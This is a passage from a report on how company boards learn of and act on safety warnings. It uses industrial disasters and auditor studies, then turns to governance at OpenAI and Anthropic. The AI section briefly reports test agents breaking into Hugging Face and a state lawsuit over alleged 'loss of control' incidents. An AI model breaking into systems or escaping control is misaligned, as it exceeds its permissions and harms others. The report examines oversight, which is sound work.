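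It is less clear what the directors knew. Carolyn Merritt, then chairman of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and risk information, according to Claims Journal. A better summary would have helped only if the directors had not already received the warnings.

The directors would not have needed an engineering degree to ask how often flammable material had escaped at each refinery and what the company did after each release. For Texas City, an honest answer to the first question would have included the 80 or more releases. The answer to the second might have shown that nobody had investigated eight serious ones from the vent stack involved in the explosion.

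OSHA had also focused on workplaces with high injury rates, and CSB found that this had left OSHA less able to prevent rare catastrophes. After the explosion, OSHA identified 301 wilful violations at the refinery.

### Macondo

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean, was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico for BP. On 20 April 2010, managers from both companies visited the rig and praised its crew for going seven years without a lost-time injury. That evening, gas surged up from the well and exploded, killing 11 people.

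BP and Transocean both relied heavily on injury figures to judge safety offshore, and the US Chemical Safety Board later criticised them for it. In 2011 Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, judged by its rate of incidents and their potential severity, although nine of its employees had died in the Deepwater Horizon disaster that year.

Transocean had mixed evidence about safety on the rig. Reviewers it had hired surveyed the crew about a month before the blowout. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, they found the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management, but 46 per cent of the crew surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

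Transocean had a similar near miss on a North Sea rig in December 2009, when gas entered the pipe connecting the rig to the well. The company drew lessons from the incident, but the commission found that Transocean did not communicate them adequately to the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

The clearest warning came on the day of the accident, when the crew ran a pressure test and the readings indicated that the well was not sealed. The people in charge attributed the readings to a harmless cause and carried on.

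No board could have learned of that test from a quarterly report in time. But Transocean's directors could have asked earlier how often gas had entered a well unexpectedly anywhere in the fleet, and whether every crew had heard what went wrong. They would probably have learned of the North Sea incident and might have made sure other crews heard about it too. No one can know whether the Macondo crew would then have read the test correctly. A board could also have asked whether crews felt free to report problems, which the CSB now advises companies to assess regularly.

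BP's directors were further from the evidence because a contractor, Transocean, owned the rig and employed most of its crew. To learn about a near miss on a Transocean rig working for another oil company, they would have needed Transocean to tell BP, and BP's managers to tell them.

### Pike River

The Pike River coal mine in New Zealand exploded on 19 November 2010, and 29 men died. Coal gives off methane, which can explode when it makes up 5 to 15 per cent of the air. *Volume 2* of the report by the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012) gives an unusually full account of what the directors saw.

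The board met monthly and received an operations report that partly covered health and safety. The safety figures were mainly injury rates and time lost through accidents, which gave directors little idea whether the mine's ventilation and gas monitoring worked. The chairman, John Dow, was comfortable with this information. The Royal Commission noted that his career had been in metal mining and that none of the directors appeared to have experience of underground coal mining.

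Dow also chaired the board's health, safety and environment committee, which was meant to meet every six months but had not met for 13 months when the explosion happened. He said this was because the full board was taking more interest in the subject. He also thought managers had plenty of chances to raise concerns with him, for instance at company dinners or barbecues.

There were several warnings below board level. The table's count of methane reports comes from the overview of the Royal Commission's *Commission's Report*.

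| Warning | What it contained | What the board did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from underground supervisors and workers in the last 48 days | 21 reports of methane at explosive levels and 27 at lower but potentially dangerous levels | Managers did not pass on many of the most serious incidents |
| Compliance audit by the consultancy Minserv, February to April 2010 | Serious problems with systems critical to safety | Dow asked the auditor how it had gone, but did not ask for his reports |
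| Risk survey by the consultancy Hawcroft, July 2010 | A methane explosion rated "possible", and missing risk assessments for gas, ventilation and mining with water jets | Directors knew of the survey but did not consider it, and Dow had not read it |

Together, the methane reports averaged one a day. Dow also said he did not know of a report that gas in one part of the mine was approaching the threshold for an outburst, a sudden release of gas and coal. He told the inquiry that such matters were for the management team, according to International Coal News.

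Pike's insurers had commissioned the Hawcroft survey. The NZ Herald listed the board's failure to see the survey among the things that had gone wrong at the company. Dow did not think it would normally come to the board, and expected site managers to raise anything important. But Hawcroft had recommended a broad risk assessment of the whole mine in 2009, and had to repeat the recommendation in 2010. Directors could have discovered this by asking whether managers had done what the insurers' consultants recommended the year before.

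Dow himself had helped bring about the Minserv audit. In August 2009 a professional colleague told him of concerns about training and culture at the mine. Dow discussed them with David Stewart, Minserv's experienced principal, who suggested an audit, and Dow referred him to a senior manager. Stewart visited the mine eight times, and Dow left management to deal with what he found. Stewart's reports went only to management, and even the health and safety manager did not see them.

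On 15 November, four days before the explosion, the board questioned the new general manager, Doug White, about safety systems. He told the directors that managing methane was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem, according to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*. They would have learned more by asking how many times methane had reached 5 per cent, the level at which it becomes explosive, since the start of October. White might not have had the number ready, because the company did not collect and analyse its incident reports systematically, but the directors would then have had good reason to be alarmed.

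In September 2010 Pike told the stock exchange that its board required monthly reports on whether managers were handling important risks effectively. The Royal Commission found, however, that Dow generally assumed "things were under control, unless told otherwise", and judged this inconsistent with his duty to hold management to account.

### The problem of hindsight

Warnings are much easier to recognise after a disaster. CSB's investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews about the Texas City explosion, and they already knew which unit had exploded. BP's directors did not have time to read that much and could not have known which few pages would matter. They also oversaw many other sites, some of which probably had alarming reports too.

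A more difficult problem is that nobody holds a public inquiry into a company that ignores a warning and has no disaster, which also limited HSE's study of ten disasters. The Baker Panel came closest, because it examined all five of BP's US refineries after the explosion at one of them, Texas City. The CSB's report notes that the panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five, including the four that had not had a similar disaster.

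An invented example shows how inquiries can mislead. Suppose that 200 of an industry's 1,000 plants have internal reports as worrying as those at Texas City, and that each of these plants has a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster each year, compared with 1 in 1,000 for each of the other 800. On average, the plants with worrying reports will have two disasters a year and the rest will have 0.8. Inquiries will therefore find ignored warnings after about 70 per cent of disasters. But about 198 of the 200 plants will get through the year without a disaster, and managers there who dismissed the warnings will seem to have been right.

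This objection is a good reason not to blame directors for every missed warning, but it is stronger for Macondo than for the other two disasters. Reviewers had recently given the rig a fairly good assessment, and the decisive evidence appeared only hours before the explosion. At Texas City, the refinery's own managers said in 2001 that a worker would be killed within three or four years without significant improvement. At Pike River, the danger was obvious without hindsight, because methane at explosive levels is dangerous whether or not it ignites. The Royal Commission concluded that mining should have stopped until the company could manage the risks.

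A warning can also be worth acting on even if it is usually a false alarm. In the invented example, a plant with a worrying report has ten times the usual risk. That would hardly justify closing all 200 plants, but it would justify asking what managers had done about the report and checking the most important repairs.

Hindsight also affects the evidence on injury rates. People remember the Deepwater Horizon's seven years without a lost-time injury because the disaster followed, and few would have remarked on a poor injury record. The three cases therefore show that a company can have reassuring injury figures shortly before a catastrophe, but not how common this is.

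Better summaries seem likely to help more with some dangers than with others. Texas City deteriorated over years and Pike River had repeated gas problems over months, so a board that saw regular figures on releases or methane could have recognized the danger in time. At Macondo, a board could at best have made sure that the crew was better prepared to interpret the pressure test.

### What data would settle the question

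Elliott and colleagues recommended that US regulators use the same identification numbers for facilities, so that researchers could link injury and accident records without matching addresses. Researchers would also need about 3,700 facilities to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 4 and 6 per cent in the earlier example. Only 3,201 facilities in the EPA's records were large enough and in the right industries for OSHA's regular injury survey, so a new study would probably have to cover more than five years. It should compare injury rates in earlier years with accidents in later ones.

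Such a study would not show whether other information in board papers gives better warning. To test that, researchers could match each plant that had a major accident with several similar plants that did not. They would collect the safety papers each board received over the previous two years and ask experts who did not know which plants had had accidents to rate how worrying the papers were. If the experts could not tell the two groups apart, the papers were of little use as warnings. If they could, the results would also show how many false alarms a board should expect. The plants' own records from the same period would show what managers had left out of the papers.

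Companies would be reluctant to hand over board papers that might later be used against them in court, so a regulator might have to collect the papers and remove the names. Regulators' own records also have gaps. BSEE has acknowledged that it does not require companies to report near misses and equipment reliability as comprehensively as some other agencies do.

Even then, catastrophes would be too rare to study directly. Researchers would have to use smaller accidents, such as leaks and minor fires, and assume that whatever predicts these also predicts catastrophes. They would need to test this as far as possible, because companies made a similar assumption when they treated injury rates as a guide to major accidents.

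## Do independent assessments tell boards the truth, and do boards act on them?

An independent risk assessment can prevent a disaster only if the assessor judges the hazard accurately, the findings reach the directors, and the directors act on them. Pike River's directors did not consider the survey their insurers had commissioned, and BP cut costs at Texas City despite critical reviews of the equipment there. At a Brazilian iron ore mine, outside engineers certified a dangerous dam as stable.

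### The certificates at Brumadinho

The mine, near the town of Brumadinho, belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. Its Dam I was 86 metres high and held 11.7 million cubic metres of tailings, according to Vale's *Clarifications on the Dam I of the Córrego do Feijão Mine*. It failed suddenly at about 12.28 p.m. on 25 January 2019 (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019, *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*). Mud buried the mine's offices and canteen, and 270 people died. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified the dam as stable the year before.

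Vale set up an investigating committee whose members included Ellen Gracie Northfleet, a retired Supreme Court judge. The company published only a summary of the committee's report, which *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse* (Jasi, 2020) describes in detail. Much of it concerns the dam's factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it. Engineers expect a structure to fail if this factor drops below 1. The engineers were particularly worried about liquefaction, in which wet tailings lose their strength and flow like a liquid.

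| Year | What outside engineers found or advised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | The factor of safety was too low, and Vale should study liquefaction | The consultancy Geoconsultoria carried out a study in 2006 |
| 2010 to 2013 | An auditor recommended a liquefaction study every year | In 2014 Geoconsultoria reinterpreted data from 2005 |
| 2016 | New tests gave unfavourable results | Geoconsultoria used a "questionable" method, and the dam kept its certificate |
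| 2017 | Risk analyses showed that the dam was fragile | Vale began installing drains but stopped after one installation fractured part of the embankment |
| 2018 | TÜV SÜD calculated a low factor of safety | TÜV SÜD certified the dam by accepting a low minimum |

Vale had therefore received accurate warnings from outsiders for 15 years, but the certificates were misleading. In 2016, a consultant working for Geoconsultoria recommended a different method, which the committee said would have indicated imminent failure.

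In 2018, TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a safety factor of about 1.09 for the dam and accepted it against a minimum of 1.05. Experts advising Vale had recommended a minimum of 1.3. At 1.09, the dam would fail if its true strength were 8 per cent below the engineers' estimate, compared with 23 per cent at 1.3. Engineers infer the strength of a whole dam from a limited number of tests, so 8 per cent is a small allowance for error.

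Both firms had other business with Vale. Geoconsultoria had designed parts of the dam that it was later hired to audit, and its founder sat on Vale's panel of geotechnical experts. TÜV SÜD also sold Vale design services, and the committee found that one of these contracts was dated the day after a meeting at which Vale reportedly pressed TÜV SÜD to issue the certificate. Prosecutors have accused Vale and TÜV SÜD of colluding to misrepresent the dam's safety. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

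The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued because Vale had sold securities to American investors. The SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated several safety audits and obtained many fraudulent certificates while publicly claiming to follow the strictest international practices. According to NYU SEED's *SEC v. Vale S.A*, a summary in a New York University database, the complaint also accused the company of concealing information from its auditors and removing those who might refuse a certificate. Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022) reported that Vale denied the allegations. In March 2023, Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million without admitting or denying them, so no court ruled on whether they were true.

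A company that can replace its auditors may get a misleading result even if every auditor is honest. Competent engineers can disagree about a doubtful dam, so suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of passing with any one firm. A company that tries up to three firms then has a 66 per cent chance of getting a certificate (1 − 0.7^3). If the directors see only the certificate, they cannot tell whether other firms refused.

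Vale's directors seem to have been in a similar position. The committee found that reports to the board were mostly positive and emphasised certification. The group that managed geotechnical risk hired the outside firms, monitored their work, and answered to the iron ore business. In 2016 the head of that business, Peter Poppinga, stopped adding tailings to the dam because of what he called "doubt" about it. He mentioned the doubt in an email to the chief executive, but did not otherwise put his reasons in writing or explain them to the company's governance bodies.

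Other inquiries were harsher. A Brazilian Senate inquiry concluded that "Vale management and the board knew the risks and decided to take them", as quoted in investors' *Amended Complaint* (2019) against the company. A separate congressional report said that an anonymous email had warned the chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, of "dams at their limit" weeks before the collapse. According to Insurance Journal, the report found that he asked staff to identify the sender instead of investigating the warning. The committee that Vale set up was less critical of the directors than the Senate inquiry, which was independent of Vale but run by politicians after a national disaster. The published evidence does not settle how much the directors knew.

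Even an excellent assessor could not have predicted the date of the collapse. The experts who studied its technical causes blamed several conditions acting together, including a slow deformation that the industry's usual instruments could not detect. But the directors did not need a date to protect the workers. Vale's emergency plan showed that mud would reach the mine's offices in about a minute, and the company never considered moving the offices. A board that knew the dam had a thin safety margin and that hundreds of people worked below it could have ordered the move without waiting for engineers to agree.

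The problem probably extended beyond one dam. After the collapse, Vale revised its September 2018 inspection reports, then declared emergencies at several other dams and evacuated the people living closest to them. Vale's *Relatório de Prestação de Contas às Recomendações do CIAEA* (2021), its account of how it carried out the committee's advice, also describes a new safety department that is separate from the business lines. Its head reports to the chief executive, and the department's pay does not depend on financial results. This resembles the structure Hopkins recommends, but the chief executive can still filter what directors hear.

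### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat examined how often paid auditors mislead and whether different incentives would make them more truthful, although it dealt with everyday pollution rather than disasters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it for two years with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

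Gujarat already required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the regulator. The researchers took 473 of these plants and randomly chose 233 for a new system, which made four changes:

1. The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
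3. Independent engineers went back to some plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers had independent measurements taken at plants in both groups, so they could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. The true figure was 59 per cent. Many reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

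These figures show that a clean report barely lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit. Of every 100 plants, 93 received a clean report, and if every violation the auditors reported was real, 52 of those 93 were over the limit. A plant with a clean report therefore had a 56 per cent chance of being over the limit, compared with 59 per cent for plants overall.

The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. That figure covers several pollutants, but if it applied equally to particulates, the chance that a plant with a clean report was breaking the limit would fall from 56 per cent to about 20 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at plants in the new one, so at least part of the improvement came from the incentives, not from the firms' honesty or skill.

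Duflo and colleagues also found that emissions from plants under the new system fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The average change was modest. If emissions followed a bell curve, a plant in the middle of the ranking would become cleaner than about 58 per cent of plants.

The experiment shows that hiring an outside auditor may achieve little if the company chooses and pays the auditor, as the EPA's 2024 rule on chemical plants allows. Both groups of plants had third-party auditors, so the experiment does not provide the comparison between third-party audits and self-audits that the EPA says it lacks. A fairer test of outside audits would have someone other than the company appoint the auditor and control the fee.

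This result may not apply to boards. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The reports went to a regulator that could punish the plants, not to directors, who might have been slower to respond. A second engineer can also check an emissions reading by measuring the same chimney, but no similar measurement can show whether a dam's chance of collapsing this year is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

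Parts of a judgement about a major hazard can still be checked. At Brumadinho, a second laboratory could have tested the tailings, and a second engineer could have repeated the stability calculation without knowing the first result. These checks would make it riskier for an assessor to report a convenient number, though they would not produce a reliable probability of disaster.

### Peach Bottom

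Accurate findings may still go only to the people they criticise. The Philadelphia Electric Company operated the two working reactors at the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania. Outsiders criticised the station repeatedly over more than two years, at first to the head of the company and later to its board.

INPO, the nuclear industry's evaluation body, studied the company in December 1985 and concluded that its performance was still declining. The following month, INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's chairman that standards at the station were "unacceptably low", according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. In June 1986 the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, proposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of errors by licensed operators. It also wrote to the chairman about what it saw as complacency among the operators.

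The chairman, James Everett, was also the chief executive, so the two letters reached the head of the board but may not have reached the directors who were supposed to oversee him. Everett may have tried to fix the problems, but the station did not improve enough. On 31 March 1987 the regulator ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

The company received another report from INPO on 11 January 1988, and this one severely criticised its corporate management. Three Mile Island Alert (2019) quotes Pate as blaming "a major breakdown in the management of a nuclear facility". This time INPO's criticism went to the board. On 29 January the Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) assured the regulator that it was acting on the recommendations in Pate's letter, with a mandate from its directors.

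The company's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February. The directors then held a special meeting, after which the company announced Joseph Paquette as its new president and Corbin McNeill as its new head of nuclear operations. Philadelphia Electric Company's *PE Elects President and Top Nuclear Officer* (1988) also announced that Everett would retire after the annual meeting in April. NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records the same changes. The reactors restarted in 1989.

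INPO succeeded in 1988 after going to the board, but the directors might have replaced the company's managers without hearing from it, because much else had changed since 1986. The station had been closed for more than nine months and was earning nothing, and the company needed the regulator's permission to restart it. Pennsylvania's government had also asked to take part in the restart proceedings and had criticised the managers.

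The case more strongly supports a narrower conclusion, that it makes little sense to rely on the chief executive to tell the board when he is the assessor's main target of criticism. The directors had the power to dismiss people, which INPO lacked. Writing to the chairman instead of the whole board does little to help if the chairman is also the chief executive, as Everett was and as Paul Kruse was at Blue Bell.

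### BP's independent expert

BP's board had its own assessor for several years. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, or Baker Panel, had recommended an independent monitor to report to the directors on whether BP was carrying out the panel's advice. The monitor was to report every year for five years, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's U.S. Refineries*.

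PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007) reported that the board had appointed L. Duane Wilson in May 2007. He had been a member of the Baker Panel, so he already knew the refineries and their problems. The drawback was that he was checking whether BP followed advice he had helped to write, not whether it was sufficient.

This arrangement came closer to what advocates of independent assessment want than INPO's evaluations, the tailings standard or the EPA's rule did. The directors appointed Wilson, and he reported to them. But his job covered only BP's five US refineries, not offshore drilling. He had been in the post for almost three years when the Macondo well blew out in April 2010.

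The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists corporate governance among the key issues in the accident. BP erred in choosing the scope of Wilson's work, and it would be unfair to blame him for the blowout, since nobody had asked him to look at drilling. The company had studied its refineries closely because one of them had exploded, but its offshore wells, which it drilled in several parts of the world, could also kill many people.

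Reports about refineries may even have made the gap harder to notice. A director who regularly hears from an independent expert on process safety could easily assume that someone independent is watching it across the company. There is no evidence that BP's directors made this mistake, but a board can guard against it by listing all the company's major hazards and noting when an independent assessor last examined each one.

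Independent reporting did not guarantee quick repairs at the refineries either. In October 2009 OSHA proposed fining BP $87 million over Texas City, mostly for failing to correct hazards as it had agreed to after the 2005 explosion. BP disputed the findings but in 2010 agreed to pay $50.6 million to settle that part of the case. The fine shows that serious questions about the refinery remained more than two years after Wilson's appointment. It does not directly measure how well the board used his reports, because some of the disagreement was about what BP had promised and by when.

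In 2012, BP's board appointed another independent expert, Carl Sandlin, to track the company's progress on the recommendations of its internal investigation into Macondo. Of the two appointments, each was a reasonable response to the most recent accident, but a board that chooses its assessors this way will tend to examine each hazard only after it has killed people.

### Risk managers at US banks

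Researchers have rarely studied how boards at many companies respond to independent advice, because few companies publish what their directors read or decide. Banks are a partial exception, because they disclose a good deal about how they organise risk management and the 2008 financial crisis tested many of them at once.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected this information by hand for more than 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They combined six features into an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether that person was among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's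 risk committee met often and whether it had an independent member with banking experience.

The researchers treated a risk officer's pay as a sign of independence because a well-paid officer probably has enough standing to argue with the heads of profitable trading desks. A junior officer may be just as accurate about a danger but easier to ignore.

The researchers compared the index with each bank's tail risk, which they measured as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year (about 13 days). Banks that had stronger risk functions before the crisis had lower tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans, better operating results and higher share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a stronger risk function in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

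*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks performed better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive.

These results fit the view that directors make better use of warnings when the person giving them has status and direct access, but they do not prove it. Cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous mortgages, in which case the officer's standing would reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli followed the same banks over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between them. This method cannot remove the effect of a change in attitude, such as when a new chief executive strengthens the risk function and sells risky assets in the same year.

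The sample also left out investment banks such as Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, which were not bank holding companies and suffered some of the worst failures. Because a chief risk officer is an employee, the studies are more relevant to Hopkins's proposal for a powerful internal safety function than to outside assessors.

The results from banks probably look better than they would elsewhere, because boards may follow advice more readily when acting on it is quick and fairly cheap. A bank's risk officer can often reduce a danger within days by selling an asset or lowering a trading limit, and can see the position change. A safety director who wants to replace a refinery's vent system needs years of spending and the cooperation of the managers who will lose production.

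### How far the evidence supports independence

The case for changing who selects and pays the assessor is the strongest, because it rests on a randomised experiment. The experiment also included repeat measurements, which probably matter too, since auditors have less to lose by pleasing the plant if nobody checks their work. A board could do both without a change in the law. Its audit committee could choose the assessor, agree the fee in advance, bar the firm from selling other services to the company and pay a second firm to repeat some of the tests. This would still be weaker than the system tested in Gujarat, where the plant's owners had no say in choosing the assessor.

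Evidence for direct reporting to the board is weaker. Peach Bottom is a single case with several other explanations, and the bank studies show only an association. There is still a good practical argument for it, because a board loses little by receiving the full report when management does. The board may need help understanding the report, and managers should have a chance to correct errors, but neither is a reason to let managers rewrite the findings. The evidence for giving assessors a broad scope comes mainly from BP's experience, but an assessor could hardly warn directors about a hazard she has no authority to examine.

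None of this evidence shows that independent assessment prevents catastrophes. The Gujarat researchers measured emissions, and the bank researchers measured losses and share prices. A direct test would be nearly impossible. If independent assessments halved a plant's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, researchers would need about 94,000 plant-years of data to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would have to follow 1,000 plants, half with the assessments and half without, for about 94 years.

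Researchers could instead test whether boards get serious defects repaired. A regulator responsible for several hundred hazardous companies could randomly divide them into four groups, choosing one plant from each:

| | Findings go to management, which summarises them for the board | Full findings go to the board and management together |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays the assessor | Group A | Group B |
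| Regulator assigns the assessor and a common fund pays | Group C | Group D |

Engineers who did not know which group a plant belonged to would inspect every plant separately from the assessors. Comparing the two sets of findings would show whether the way assessors are appointed affects their accuracy. Six months later the engineers would return to see which defects the companies had repaired. If boards that received only a summary got 40 per cent of serious defects repaired, and boards that received the full findings got 55 per cent, about 350 companies, counting one defect at each, would be enough to detect the difference.

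The researchers would have to tell companies in every group about any immediate danger right away, which would make the groups more alike and the effect harder to detect. They should also record how much managers disclose to the assessors, because managers in groups B and D might become more secretive if the board would see everything. Direct reporting could then make the assessments less accurate while making boards more responsive, and only an experiment that measured both could show which effect was larger.

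## What boards of frontier AI companies are told and what they can stop

A frontier AI company releases new models several times a year, so its directors have regular chances to stop a hazardous model before it reaches the public. However, they seldom make the release decision themselves. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). To overrule him, directors need the authority to do so and enough information before the launch to know whether they should.

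### The 2023 crisis at OpenAI

OpenAI's early board had plenty of authority. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains. On 17 November 2023 they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees, who held valuable shares, revolted, and Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

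One of those directors, Helen Toner, later said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

The new board rejected her account. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, and a fellow director, Larry Summers, replied that ChatGPT had begun as a research project using a model already more than eight months old. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Taylor and Summers played down the launch but did not settle whether the previous directors had known of it. If management thought the launch too minor to mention, the board was relying on management to judge the importance of a product that went on to transform the company.

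### The powers of OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first it only made recommendations to the full board, and its four leaders included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, 2024).

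Two state attorneys general later put the committee on a firmer footing. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Because a charity controlled the business, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Both agreed in October 2025 not to object, on conditions that appear in nearly the same terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

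1. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
2. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
3. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company.
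4. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
5. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.
6. Within a year, at least one other director must serve only on the foundation's board.

California's version also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

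The second condition addresses the problem in the example of the £5 billion company, whose shareholders would gain from a plant that did more harm than good. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider such a gain. But a rule about motives is hard to enforce, because a director who wants an early launch can usually find a safety argument for it, such as the claim that wider use reveals faults sooner.

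The power to halt a release is easier to verify, and it doesn't depend on the company having set the right thresholds. The committee can still act if testers find a danger that nobody had thought of when the thresholds were set.

Outsiders cannot tell how far the approval right extends, for example whether the committee must approve restarting a training run after an accident. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. OpenAI also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

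This matters because a model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during testing, when the committee had no release to halt.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information before a final review had held up a model. He also said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

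Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, though OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee will act, but it does not show how well the committee recognises danger. A week's delay to finish tests and a three-month delay over a dangerous ability would each count as one request. Managers' lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, because they have little reason to fight a short delay.

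### What OpenAI's directors receive

In September 2024, OpenAI said that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of a new model, o1. It said both would continue to get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. Committee members would also meet regularly with OpenAI's safety and security teams, and the full board would get periodic briefings. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of these papers or said who writes them. Its own staff presumably write most of them, since they run most of the tests.

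Under the agreements, Kolter also receives everything regularly shared with the company's board, plus any additional information on AI safety and security that the board gets. However, this right covers only what someone has chosen to give the directors.

The committee can ask for more, but its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation could probably get such help, because California's memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what those are, the foundation's board decides.

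The foundation's directors have had little independence from the company. Until September 2026, all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and so were largely supervising themselves. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The foundation also owns about 26 per cent of the company, worth close to $200 billion, and has more to give away if the company prospers. Ellen Aprill, a charity law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

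In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, which appears to satisfy the requirement for a second separate director. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will now stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

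Christiano is only one member of the committee, but unlike Pike River's directors, he has studied his company's main hazard for years and does not need management to tell him how serious it is. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and called these figures subjective. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

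The attorneys general can also put pressure on the company directly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has ruled on the claims. The October 2025 conditions may also be less durable than they look. They can change if both sides agree, and one academic critic told Fortune (2026) he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes to make it easier to sell shares to the public.

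### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have no rule like OpenAI's on safety decisions. They must balance investors' interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its mission of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic has acknowledged that this legal form allows directors to put the public first but does not make them answerable to anyone if they fail to do so.

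Anthropic's remedy is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls these shares, an addition to the usual legal form, the company's main innovation. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, as Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted on an online forum.

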